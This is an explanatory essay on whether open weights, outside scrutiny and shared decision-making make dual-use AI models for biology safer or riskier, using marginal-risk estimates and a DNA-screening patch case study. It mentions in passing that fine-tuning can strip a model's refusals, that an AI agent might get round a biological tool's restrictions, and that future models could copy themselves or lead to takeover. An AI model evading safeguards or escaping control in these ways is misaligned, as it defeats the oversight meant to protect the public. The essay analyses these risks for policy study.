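# Open governance of dual-use AI and the risk of biological misuse

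## What open governance means for AI models that could be misused in biology

Artificial intelligence (AI) models help biologists design drugs, interpret genomes and plan experiments, and some of the same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon. Specialists call such technology dual-use. "Open governance" means arrangements that let people outside the developer see, comment on or share in decisions about a model. Some people argue that dual-use models are safer when outsiders can inspect them and share in these decisions. Others argue that openness, especially publishing a finished model for anyone to download, gives more people access to dangerous help.

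### Language models and biological models

The dispute concerns two kinds of model. General language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text and reply in ordinary language. They can explain a scientific paper, suggest why an experiment failed or write the code for an analysis. Biological AI models learn mainly from biological data, such as the sequence of building blocks in DNA or proteins. A biological model may predict a protein's shape from its sequence, or propose a new sequence that should do a particular job. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* lists AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 as recent breakthroughs. AlphaFold 3 predicts how biological molecules fit together, and Evo 2 models DNA at the scale of whole genomes.

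Researchers have since used a biological model to design entire viruses that infect bacteria, not people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts contributed to, treats the work as the first case of generative AI design at the scale of a genome. Scientific American reported that the model is open-source and that other people have already adapted it to new tasks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, regularly surveys the field. Its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) found that large biological models still do poorly on cases unlike their training data, such as the effects of viral mutations. Smaller tools built for one purpose often perform better.

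People worry about the two kinds of model for different reasons. Rosetta Commons, a community of scientists who develop protein-modelling software, describes both concerns in *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*. A chatbot might teach a novice about an existing threat, whereas a more skilled person might combine a language model with specialised biological software to design a new one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) calls the first danger "lowering barriers to entry" and the second "raising the ceiling of harm".

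The Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, is mostly concerned with what happens when chatbots and biological models are used together. Their combined use makes it too simple to attribute the lower barrier to chatbots and the higher ceiling to biological models. Many biological tools are hard to use because someone has to choose the right one, prepare its inputs and interpret its outputs. AI agents (language models that can plan and operate other software) are beginning to do parts of that job. An agent might also find a way round a restriction set by a biological tool's maker, which testing either model alone could miss.

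The two kinds also differ greatly in openness. Several large companies added safeguards to their language models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Most biological AI tools, by contrast, can already be downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 of these tools, which found that only 3% had any safeguards.

### Weights, training data, fine-tuning and safeguards

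The core of a finished AI model is a very large set of numbers called its weights. To train the model, a computer repeatedly runs examples from the training data through it, measures how far the output is from what it should be, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Training a leading general model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them has what that money produced.

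Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data. It costs far less than the original training and has many ordinary uses, such as adapting a model to medical note-taking or to a language that its developer neglected. But Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training through fine-tuning that looks harmless.

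A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers can build one into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests or by leaving hazardous data out of training. They can also put filters around the model to check each request and answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 illustrate the difference because they are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable 5 for general use with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, to a small number of trusted partners.

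With hosted access, the model stays on computers that the developer or another provider controls, and users send it requests. The host can refuse a request, record it or close the user's account. With open weights, anyone can download the model and run it privately. The download does not include the filters on the host's computers, fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals, and nobody can recall the copies.

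"Open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things, although companies and journalists often use them interchangeably. Many developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Developers can choose from many levels of access, from secrecy to full publication. A company may keep a model entirely to itself, offer it through an app, let programmers connect their own software to it, or let customers fine-tune it without seeing the weights. More open options are to publish the weights alone, to publish the weights, code and data under a restrictive licence, or to publish everything with no limits on use.

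### Decisions, scrutiny and the model itself

All of those steps concern one thing, the model. Two others can be open or closed as well.

- **Decisions:** who has a say in whether to build a model, what safeguards it needs, and whether and how to release it.
- **Scrutiny:** who may test the model or its safeguards, and who may publish what they find.
- **The model itself:** who can obtain the weights, the code and the training data.

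The case for treating open decision-making separately from open access goes back to two papers from 2023. One of them, *Democratising AI*, distinguishes four things people mean by the phrase: wider use, wider participation in development, a wider share of the profits, and wider influence over governance. It argues that the first three are not good in themselves, because their value depends on whether they match the interests of the people they affect. If asked, those people might sometimes prefer restrictions, so an open decision-making process could lead to limits on access to a model.

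*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) acknowledges that publishing a model moves some influence from large laboratories to other researchers and developers, but finds that it does little to increase the wider public's influence. It also finds that the decision to publish is itself consequential and that a private laboratory should not make it alone.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of large models. They count decentralised governance among the benefits of open weights, since more people gain real influence over how AI is developed, evaluated and governed. That seems right, but the influence begins only after the release, when nobody can reverse the developer's decision to publish the weights.

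In practice, the three do not always occur together. Claude Mythos 5.1 is a closed model that only vetted people and organisations can access directly. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Outside reviewers agreed with this conclusion in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, but warned that the same level of evaluation would probably be too shallow for stronger models. Outsiders can also test a model directly while its weights are still private. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports a joint test by the British and American governments' AI institutes of a Chinese model ahead of its planned open-weight release in July 2026. The test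 covered hacking abilities, not biology.

Özcan and colleagues recount that Meta published the weights of its most advanced series of models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. The public could download the models but could not see how Meta had judged the risk. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) goes further by publishing the reasoning behind the release of CWM, an open model. It found that CWM did no better than comparable open models on biology and chemistry tests, and concluded that release was unlikely to add to catastrophic risk. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already possible. Publishing the argument has some value because outsiders can criticise it, but the developers still ran the tests, chose the comparison and made the decision.

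Scrutiny also varies in depth. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares the two models' system cards (the technical reports that companies publish about their models) with earlier ones from Anthropic and with those of OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and checkable the documents are, without testing the models. A tester with hosted access can check some of a system card's claims, but some research on how a model works inside requires the weights.

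### Why biology is a hard case

Almost all biological research poses little risk to society, and AI tools for biology mostly serve medicine. But the dangerous remainder uses much of the same knowledge. To develop a vaccine, scientists need to know how a virus gets past the immune system, and that knowledge has an obvious harmful use. In one early demonstration with software, researchers made trivial changes to a tool meant to make molecules less toxic so that it made them more toxic. A rule against "dangerous biology" would therefore be hard to write without also restricting a good deal of ordinary medicine.

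Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, try to draw the line more narrowly. They start from American policy on laboratory research, which already names the experimental outcomes that call for a risk assessment, such as making a pathogen (a microbe that causes disease) more transmissible or more harmful, or making vaccines and treatments less effective. For each outcome, they ask what an AI model would need to be able to do to help bring it about, and they call those abilities "capabilities of concern". They avoid a list of named pathogens because modern biotechnology uses parts from many organisms, so a list goes out of date, and because it can give a false sense of security about whatever it leaves out.

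They also say evaluators should first test for capabilities that could enable, speed up or simplify the creation of a pathogen transmissible enough to start a pandemic in people, or a comparable outbreak among animals or plants. A toxin can kill many people, but it does not spread between them. This priority differs from that of ordinary laboratory safety, which focuses more on frequent, smaller accidents. Concern about large outbreaks also accounts for much of the alarm within the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who trained as a biologist, called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about", citing its destructive potential and the difficulty of defence, as The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reported. The list of capabilities is largely a forecast, though. When the paper came out in May 2025, scientists had fully realised and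 validated only one of its examples.

A design on a computer also harms nobody until someone makes it, which is difficult. AI-generated designs often fail, so researchers must test them in a laboratory. Rosetta Commons regards the step from digital design to working protein as the largest barrier to misuse. Biosecurity specialists are less reassured. The Belfer Center judges that physical bottlenecks still matter but are weakening. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI* similarly says that building an engineered virus from an AI design is not trivial, but that the technological barriers keep falling. Laboratory trials have so far given mixed results on how much a model helps someone doing laboratory work.

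One remaining barrier is DNA synthesis screening. Researchers who design a protein or a genome usually order the DNA from a specialist supplier, and many suppliers voluntarily check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. In the United States, existing rules cover federally funded research but do not bind every private company. In spring 2026, NTI noted the first serious bipartisan bill to make screening mandatory. Screening matters to the debate over openness because it works whether the design came from an open model, a closed one or no model at all. However, the Frontier Model Forum expects that suppliers will have to keep adapting their software as AI design improves.

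Scrutiny is also harder in biology. Testers in most fields can publish a test along with its result, but a biological test may itself be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. Some companies have withheld the content of their biological evaluations for this reason, and treaties and national security laws restrict what researchers may try. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that secrecy may reduce the hazard but makes it harder for independent experts to check the quality of a test or compare it with others. Pannu and colleagues suggest a secure private channel through which developers could share their evaluations with each other and with governments, which would widen scrutiny without making the evaluations public.

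### The main parties

Open-science researchers build many of the biological models. Academic norms and incentives push them to publish code and weights. Publishing also lets other scientists check the work and lets laboratories with little money use the same tools as rich ones. For example, the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released its protein-design tool RFdiffusion3 as open-source software in December 2025. Many of these scientists also believe that biological AI helps defenders more than attackers.

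Biosecurity centres such as NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, where several of Pannu's co-authors work, study how to prevent biological attacks and accidents. They tend to favour testing before release and limits on the riskiest models, but they do not oppose open science. Pannu and colleagues want regulators to use "a scalpel rather than an ax", and NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* looks for arrangements between fully open and fully closed.

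AI companies differ in how openly they release their models. Anthropic restricts its models with the fewest safeguards to vetted users, while OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some models and keep their most capable systems on controlled services, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Chinese developers have made open weights central to their strategy, but the risks are discussed there too. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer who plans to publish weights should set stricter warning levels in its tests, because it will have few controls left afterwards.

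Governments test models, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, and also regulate them. Their rules have tended to fit general models better than biological ones. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than a set amount of computing power, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act excludes models used only for scientific research. So for many biological models, the scientists who made them still decide whether to publish.

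## How openness can lower or raise the risk of misuse

Publishing a model may help someone carry out an attack, but it may also help others prevent one. Which effect is larger depends partly on what attackers and defenders could already do without the model.

### When publishing helps defenders more

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and product reviews. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, saying that malicious people could easily build their own version, defenders needed to study the threat, and secrecy was a weak defence. Two master's students built their own copy of the model and published it to show that holding it back was futile. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether such arguments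 hold outside software.

Publication helps attackers only if they would not otherwise have got the knowledge and can use it. It therefore makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in the zone depends on what researchers publish. A new scientific insight mostly helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves, while code helps people with less skill. Model weights are most useful to people who could not have paid to train the model.

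Publication helps defenders if it gives them new information, if it leads more people to look for a fix, and if a good fix exists and is easy to distribute. Software flaws meet these conditions well. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and an automatic update delivers it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the same flaw on their own, so publication gives them little.

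Knowledge of how to make a pathogen helps defenders less, because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, such as HIV, which still has no vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publication looks better when scientists can develop a treatment reasonably quickly. Their extreme example of knowledge that favours attackers is nuclear engineering, where the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. A biological AI model favours attackers less than that, since the same weights may help to design a vaccine.

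They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They base this on examples, mostly of fake text and fake voices, rather than on counts of outcomes. They leave out all benefits unrelated to security, such as medical progress, so a release that fails their test might still be worth making.

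### Added risk, compared with what?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the question of what attackers could do anyway into a procedure. They argue that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, which analysts can measure against closed models or against older technology such as web search. A complete analysis has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
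2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the existing risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily defences could adapt, including with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Gopal and colleagues reported in 2023 that an open language model could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic. Kapoor and colleagues object that this information was already on the internet. They graded seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. In their assessment, Gopal and colleagues identified a threat but did not describe the risk that existed without open models, show that open models added to it, discuss how defences could adapt or set out their uncertainties.

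The procedure does not always favour openness. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable added risk, because open image models had made such pictures much easier for non-experts to produce and good defences were hard to find. They found little added risk from automated searches for software flaws. For biological weapons, they thought the research of the time could not settle how much risk open models added.

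Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. It leaves the added risk unknown rather than zero. They do not offer their procedure as a complete rule for deciding on a release, because it gives no way to weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### A worked example

A simple formula brings these ideas together:

**expected successful attacks = people who try × chance that each succeeds × share that defences fail to stop**

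The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 100 people try to carry out a biological attack in a decade. Each has a 0.1% chance of success unaided and a 0.2% chance with a certain model's help. Suppose also, to begin with, that defences stop none of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

| Situation | Calculation | Expected successes in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 × 0.1% | 0.10 |
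| Hosted access that denies help to 80 people | (80 × 0.1%) + (20 × 0.2%) | 0.12 |
| Open weights | 100 × 0.2% | 0.20 |

An expected value of 0.2 means about one successful attack in every five such decades, compared with about one in every eight with hosted access. Openness may also improve defences, for instance by letting more scientists work on them. To bring the expected value down from 0.20 to the 0.12 of hosted access, the improved defences would have to stop 40% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

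The added risk also depends on what open weights are compared with. They add 0.10 expected successes compared with no model, and 0.08 compared with hosted access. If an equally capable open model is already on the internet, they add no risk and give defenders nothing new, because all 100 people and the defenders can get the same help from that model.

If a developer instead expects an equally capable open model to appear in four months, a thirtieth of a decade, holding back avoids about 0.003 expected successes (0.08 divided by 30). The value of holding back therefore depends heavily on how far open models trail closed ones.

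The example's assumption that hosted access turns away 80 people out of 100 is generous. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since people can get round their safeguards too. The example may also overstate how many people could use open weights. Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced people to account for most of the misuse risk, because the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune.

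*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula, which multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm from each success. It then multiplies the harm that AI adds by a number for the form of release. This number is 1 for public hosted access, lower for more restricted access, and can be higher for open weights. In the invented example, it would be 5 for open weights, because open weights add 0.10 to the risk that exists without the model and hosted access adds 0.02.

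For hacking, Anterola and colleagues chose these multipliers without supporting data. For biology, they found the evidence too limited to estimate expected harm. Estimating it is difficult partly because an attack has several stages, and its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. A model that explains the science very well may barely change the overall chance if the practical stages remain very unlikely to succeed. But an analyst who considers only one way to complete a stage will underestimate the danger if there are others.

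They also assumed that AI brings no benefits to defenders. To test how much this mattered for hacking, they instead assumed that AI defences cancelled 75% of the harm from the most common kinds of attack. Their estimate of the yearly harm fell from about $68 billion to about $31 billion. Leaving out defence can therefore make an estimate far too high, although even the lower figure was well above their $1 billion reference point.

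### If someone else will publish anyway

The case in which a release adds no risk is the most convenient for developers and the most disputed. CWM's developers relied on a version of it to justify their release. But small increases in risk can add up when many developers reason this way in turn. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five open models come out one after another and each raises the chance of success by 0.02 percentage points over the last. Each release adds only 0.02 expected successes, but together they raise the total from 0.10 to 0.20.

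If each AI release is judged against the previous one, the baseline keeps moving and the total risk can grow without anyone noticing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging open-weight releases this way a "slippery slope".

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies take competitors' future models into account when judging the risk their own models add, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked Google DeepMind down because its safety framework allows the company to justify deploying a model by comparing the risk it adds with that of competitors.

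Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard the argument that an equal model is, or soon will be, available anyway. They think a researcher should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" rather than what difference one publication makes. This seems too strict when an equal model is already available, since holding back then prevents no attacks. It is more persuasive when the other model is only predicted, because developers watch each other, and one company's decision to wait may affect whether the next one publishes.

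A fixed baseline would avoid some of the confusion. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical rates and past cases to estimate the risk without language models, then adds the risk due to AI. Measured this way, the five hypothetical releases add 0.10 in total, even if each adds little to the one before. A developer could reasonably publish both the risk added by the new model and the total increase since the baseline.

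### An estimate for open weights

In the forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) considers models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Anthropic has since concluded that Mythos 5.1 has roughly this capability. Greenblatt tries to quantify the difference between a world in which developers release such models with open weights and one in which they do not and hosted models have good safeguards.

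Greenblatt estimates that open release would cause about 100,000 extra deaths a year in expectation, mostly from a small chance of a very large disaster. He puts the deaths from Covid at about 30 million and thinks that open models of this kind would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". Multiplying 30 million by 0.1% gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. The rest must come from the probability being higher than 0.1% and from the possibility of worse events, such as a deadlier pandemic or a first attack that inspires others.

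Greenblatt estimates the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million. To offset this, open weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than hosted access to the same model would, and he doubts they would.

Greenblatt nevertheless concludes in the post that releasing these models is probably beneficial overall. Greenblatt worries most that people will lose control of much more powerful future AI systems, and estimates a roughly 30% chance of an AI takeover. Even a small reduction in this risk could outweigh 100,000 deaths a year. Open weights could help reduce it by letting researchers outside AI companies study how models work and how to make them safer, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. But the deaths would result fairly directly from the releases, while the benefit is speculative, so Greenblatt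 would not campaign for such releases and advises people worried about loss of control not to campaign against them.

This conclusion depends on several conditions. The benefit would be much smaller if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. Greenblatt would probably oppose open release once models could greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help. Greenblatt also expects the biological risk to be much higher once models could speed up the development of new weapons. The post also suggests that removing virology from the training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and that much better DNA synthesis screening could remove most of the risk from models at the level of ability discussed.

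Commenters on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* challenged its assessment of both the benefits and the risks of release. One had looked for safety research that used the largest open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found very little, because researchers mostly used smaller models. If so, developers could release only their smaller models and still preserve most of the benefit to safety research. Greenblatt replied that research on large models should grow as the tools improve, but agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain.

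Another commenter observed that terrorists already have cheap ways to do enormous damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt replied that the estimate requires only a few slightly competent attempts. That is a fair reply for a probability this low, but it means the result depends on a handful of people whom nobody can count. A third reader asked where the 0.1% came from and thought it too low. The post contains no calculation, only a note that the author understood the estimate to be similar to those of experts. Others raised harms that the post had not counted, such as the help open weights would give a state like North Korea, which probably could not build a leading model from scratch.

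### What researchers can measure and what they have to guess

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) multiplies six factors to estimate the risk of an epidemic started by an individual or a group of up to five people. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to complete a difficult virology task and also helps with planning, and that nobody adds new protections. Under these assumptions, it estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise by about 12,000 a year.

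Righetti estimates a larger increase in probability than Greenblatt but fewer deaths, mainly because Righetti counts any epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths and uses a central figure of 2.5 million, far below Greenblatt's 30 million. The two estimates are not interchangeable, because they also make different comparisons. Righetti estimates the effect of a new ability with no further safeguards, whereas Greenblatt estimates the effect of open weights compared with well-protected hosted models.

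The uncertainty within each estimate is much greater than the gap between them. Righetti's 90% range for the higher probability runs from 0.15% to 13% a year. Six experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimate had the probability rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Righetti also rated the evidence for each factor:

| Factor | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People with the necessary education and money | High | Statistics on degrees and wealth |
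| Chance of success in a laboratory | Low | Experts disagree, but trials could help |
| Chance of overcoming practical obstacles and avoiding detection | Medium | Comparisons with other plots and crimes |
| Share of people who would try | Low | Few past cases, comparisons with other violence, and surveys |
| Chance that an attack grows into an epidemic | Low | No public estimate, only outer limits |
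| Deaths in an epidemic | High | Records of natural pandemics |

Of the factors with weak evidence, the chance of success in a laboratory is the easiest to study, because researchers can give some volunteers a model, give others only the internet, and compare the results. The share of people who would try is the hardest to study, because public records miss plots that failed early or that the police kept quiet. For one poison, American records suggest about one incident every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that the true number was more than ten a year. Security agencies may have better information than academics do.

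Other researchers have filled this gap differently. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) uses the number of mass murders in 2017, which was 30, as its rate of attempts, although this is a count of a different crime. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) instead uses the verbal scale of British intelligence assessments. It rates AI help with planning as "likely or probable" to increase both the number of terrorist attempts and their success rate, with moderate confidence. This scale reflects the uncertainty better than an exact figure, but its ratings can't be multiplied to calculate risk.

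More people may also attempt misuse if success looks more likely. Righetti therefore assumes that the share of science graduates who would try doubles once AI raises the chance of success. The worked example assumed 100 attempts both with and without the model, so it may understate the effect of open weights.

Two further inputs matter specifically for openness. The first is the share of would-be attackers whom safeguards on hosted models block. Independent testers could estimate part of this by trying to defeat the safeguards, though they would still have to guess how skilled and persistent real attackers are. The second is the share of attacks that defences would stop only because a model was open. The security case for open weights depends on this second share, which neither Greenblatt nor Righetti estimates.

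## Public scrutiny: finding flaws and getting them fixed

People who favour public scrutiny argue that a system becomes safer as more independent people test it. This requires that someone can examine the system, find a flaw and report it to the owner, who must then fix it and get the fix to every copy in use. If a tester publishes a flaw and a later step fails, attackers learn about a weakness they can still exploit.

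### What happens with software flaws

Most of the evidence on public scrutiny comes from software. A researcher who finds a security flaw often tells the maker privately and sets a date for publishing it. The US government's cybersecurity agency, for example, may publish a flaw 45 days after first trying to contact the maker, whether or not a patch exists. The deadline pressures makers who would rather wait to fix the flaw.

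Publishing flaws does seem to press software makers into fixing them. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that publication made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But attackers benefit from the information too. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that attacks jumped when a patch revealed a flaw that had been secret, and then gradually declined. Attackers can learn from a patch what was wrong and exploit the flaw on any computer whose owner has not yet installed the patch.

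Fixing flaws can now take longer than finding them. In 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws. In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) point out that searches on this scale can find flaws faster than institutions can check and repair them. When that happens, adding more testers does little for safety until the repairs catch up.

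### Where the comparison with biology fails

*Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (Millett, 2024) considers what might go wrong when someone finds a way round DNA synthesis screening. Millett, who works at the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), argues that a 45-day countdown to publication may be a bad idea because the gap may take longer to close, or may be impossible to close. A virus that spreads between people could also do far more damage than a computer virus.

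Trump and colleagues would rather end secrecy when specific work is finished, such as an updated screening tool or a completed audit, than on a set date. That suits biology better, but it removes the pressure a deadline puts on slow makers. Someone outside the company would have to check that the work was under way.

Reporting is also weak. Google pays more than $31,000 for reports of some software flaws, while the makers of screening tools often have a tiny fraction of a large software company's resources. It is also less clear what counts as a flaw, for example when a supplier lets a customer order a gene that might be hazardous but that no law controls. A tester who checks a suspected gap without permission could be mistaken for a criminal, and the laws against spreading weapons are very different from those against misusing computers. In 2024 Millett called for a safe and reliable reporting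 system. Two years later, Trump and colleagues still found no settled protocol for handling a biological danger discovered with an AI model.

A larger group of testers is more likely to find a gap, but also more likely to include someone who reveals it before anyone has a fix. If ten people know about a gap and nine think it should stay secret, the tenth can still announce it, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

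Because a limited number of commercial suppliers make most synthetic genes, a fix in biology has to reach fewer places than a patch for a popular computer program. This advantage may shrink if more laboratories buy desktop machines that print DNA.

Outsiders have tested these suppliers uninvited, but such tests can be hard to interpret. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported in May 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had been willing to fill orders that could have contributed to making a dangerous virus. Twelve of the companies belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen. The consortium called the study misleading, saying that the companies knew the orders came from people connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT)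 and that its members had screened both the orders and the customers correctly.

Both sides have a point. A supplier may reasonably trust a well-known laboratory, and then the test is weak evidence of how a stranger would have fared. But an attacker might also work at a respected institution or pretend to. The two sides could have settled much of this by agreeing on the test conditions beforehand, and Millett wants testers to get consent in any case. However, a supplier who knows about a test may be more careful than usual.

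### A gap in DNA screening

The best-documented fix in this field began in autumn 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They found that open-source AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software did not reliably recognise them. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

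Horvitz and Wittmann had to decide early on whom to tell. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council came to the workshop with the paper in hand and advised against distributing it. Horvitz and Wittmann worked with the chief executives and chief scientists of two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. The group later grew to include policymakers, biosecurity organisations and makers of screening software.

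Under the rule described in Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was considered already close enough to the problem to be told about it. Jacob Beal, who works on screening software at the company RTX BBN, said "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them". The rule resembles Shevlane and Dafoe's point that publication gives little to people who could have found the same thing themselves.

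The group worked in secret for 10 months, using a response plan borrowed from teams that handle urgent software flaws. It posted a first paper in December 2024, about 14 months after the workshop, and published in *Science* on 2 October 2025. Horvitz explains in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that the group delayed disclosure until suppliers had widely adopted the protective measures.

In the first small trial, nearly all the redesigned sequences passed screening. The later study included more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that some of the tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences before the patches. After the patches, the tools caught an average of 97% of the designs that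 seemed most likely to work.

The 97% figure is an average over several tools, so a particular supplier's tool may do better or worse. It excludes designs that the researchers judged, using computer measures, less likely to work. It also counts designs rather than attackers, and someone who places several orders has more chances of getting one through but also more chances of alerting a supplier.

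### Whether the redesigned proteins work

The gap was never very dangerous if the redesigned proteins don't work. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies*, using harmless proteins as stand-ins so that nobody had to make a toxin. Computer models predicted that many designs would have the right shape, but that did not guarantee that the real proteins would work.

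They concluded that AI tools in common use in early 2024 could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped detection. Checking the designs also took a lot of time, skill and money. Results differed by type of protein. In a summary of laboratory tests, Rosetta Commons notes that simple proteins often kept their function after redesign, while enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) did not.

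These results make the original flaw look less alarming, although the group could not have known that in 2023. They also show why a computer study alone is weak evidence of danger. If the researchers had published their first finding immediately, readers would have learned about the gap in screening but not that the designs often fail.

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then gave four patched tools a harder test. Two did well with no further changes, and the makers of the other two improved their results with upgraded versions. The researchers conclude that patched tools work against the protein-design software in wide use today. They expect the protection to weaken as that software improves, because the tools mostly look for resemblance to known threats. A replacement would have to predict what a sequence does, and no such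 tool is ready for everyday use.

A single round of scrutiny is not enough. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* notes that American agencies have recommended testing biological defences with simulated attacks since at least 2004.

Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* says that the group distributed the patch to DNA suppliers worldwide, but the patch helps only suppliers that screen. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes the adoption of screening as limited, with cost a major barrier. According to *India's DNA synthesis landscape*, companies in India that sell within the country have no duty to screen orders or customers.

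Supporters of openness can claim part of the credit for this repair. Horvitz and Wittmann chose their own target, and they could run the test because other scientists had published the design tools. But those tools had also created the gap, and the public played no part until the patches were in place. Horvitz and Wittmann could also reach chief executives and White House staff, while a student who found the same gap might not have known whom to contact.

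### Evo 2 and the copies nobody can update

The screening patch reached suppliers because they run their own software and wanted it to work. The case of Evo 2, an AI model of DNA, was different. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, and its partners released the model in February 2025 and let anyone download the weights, code and training data.

As a safeguard, the makers of Arc Institute's Evo 2 model left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. *Evo 2* reports that, in tests of this safeguard, the model did worse on tasks involving human viruses and its attempts at proteins from dangerous viruses were "effectively random".

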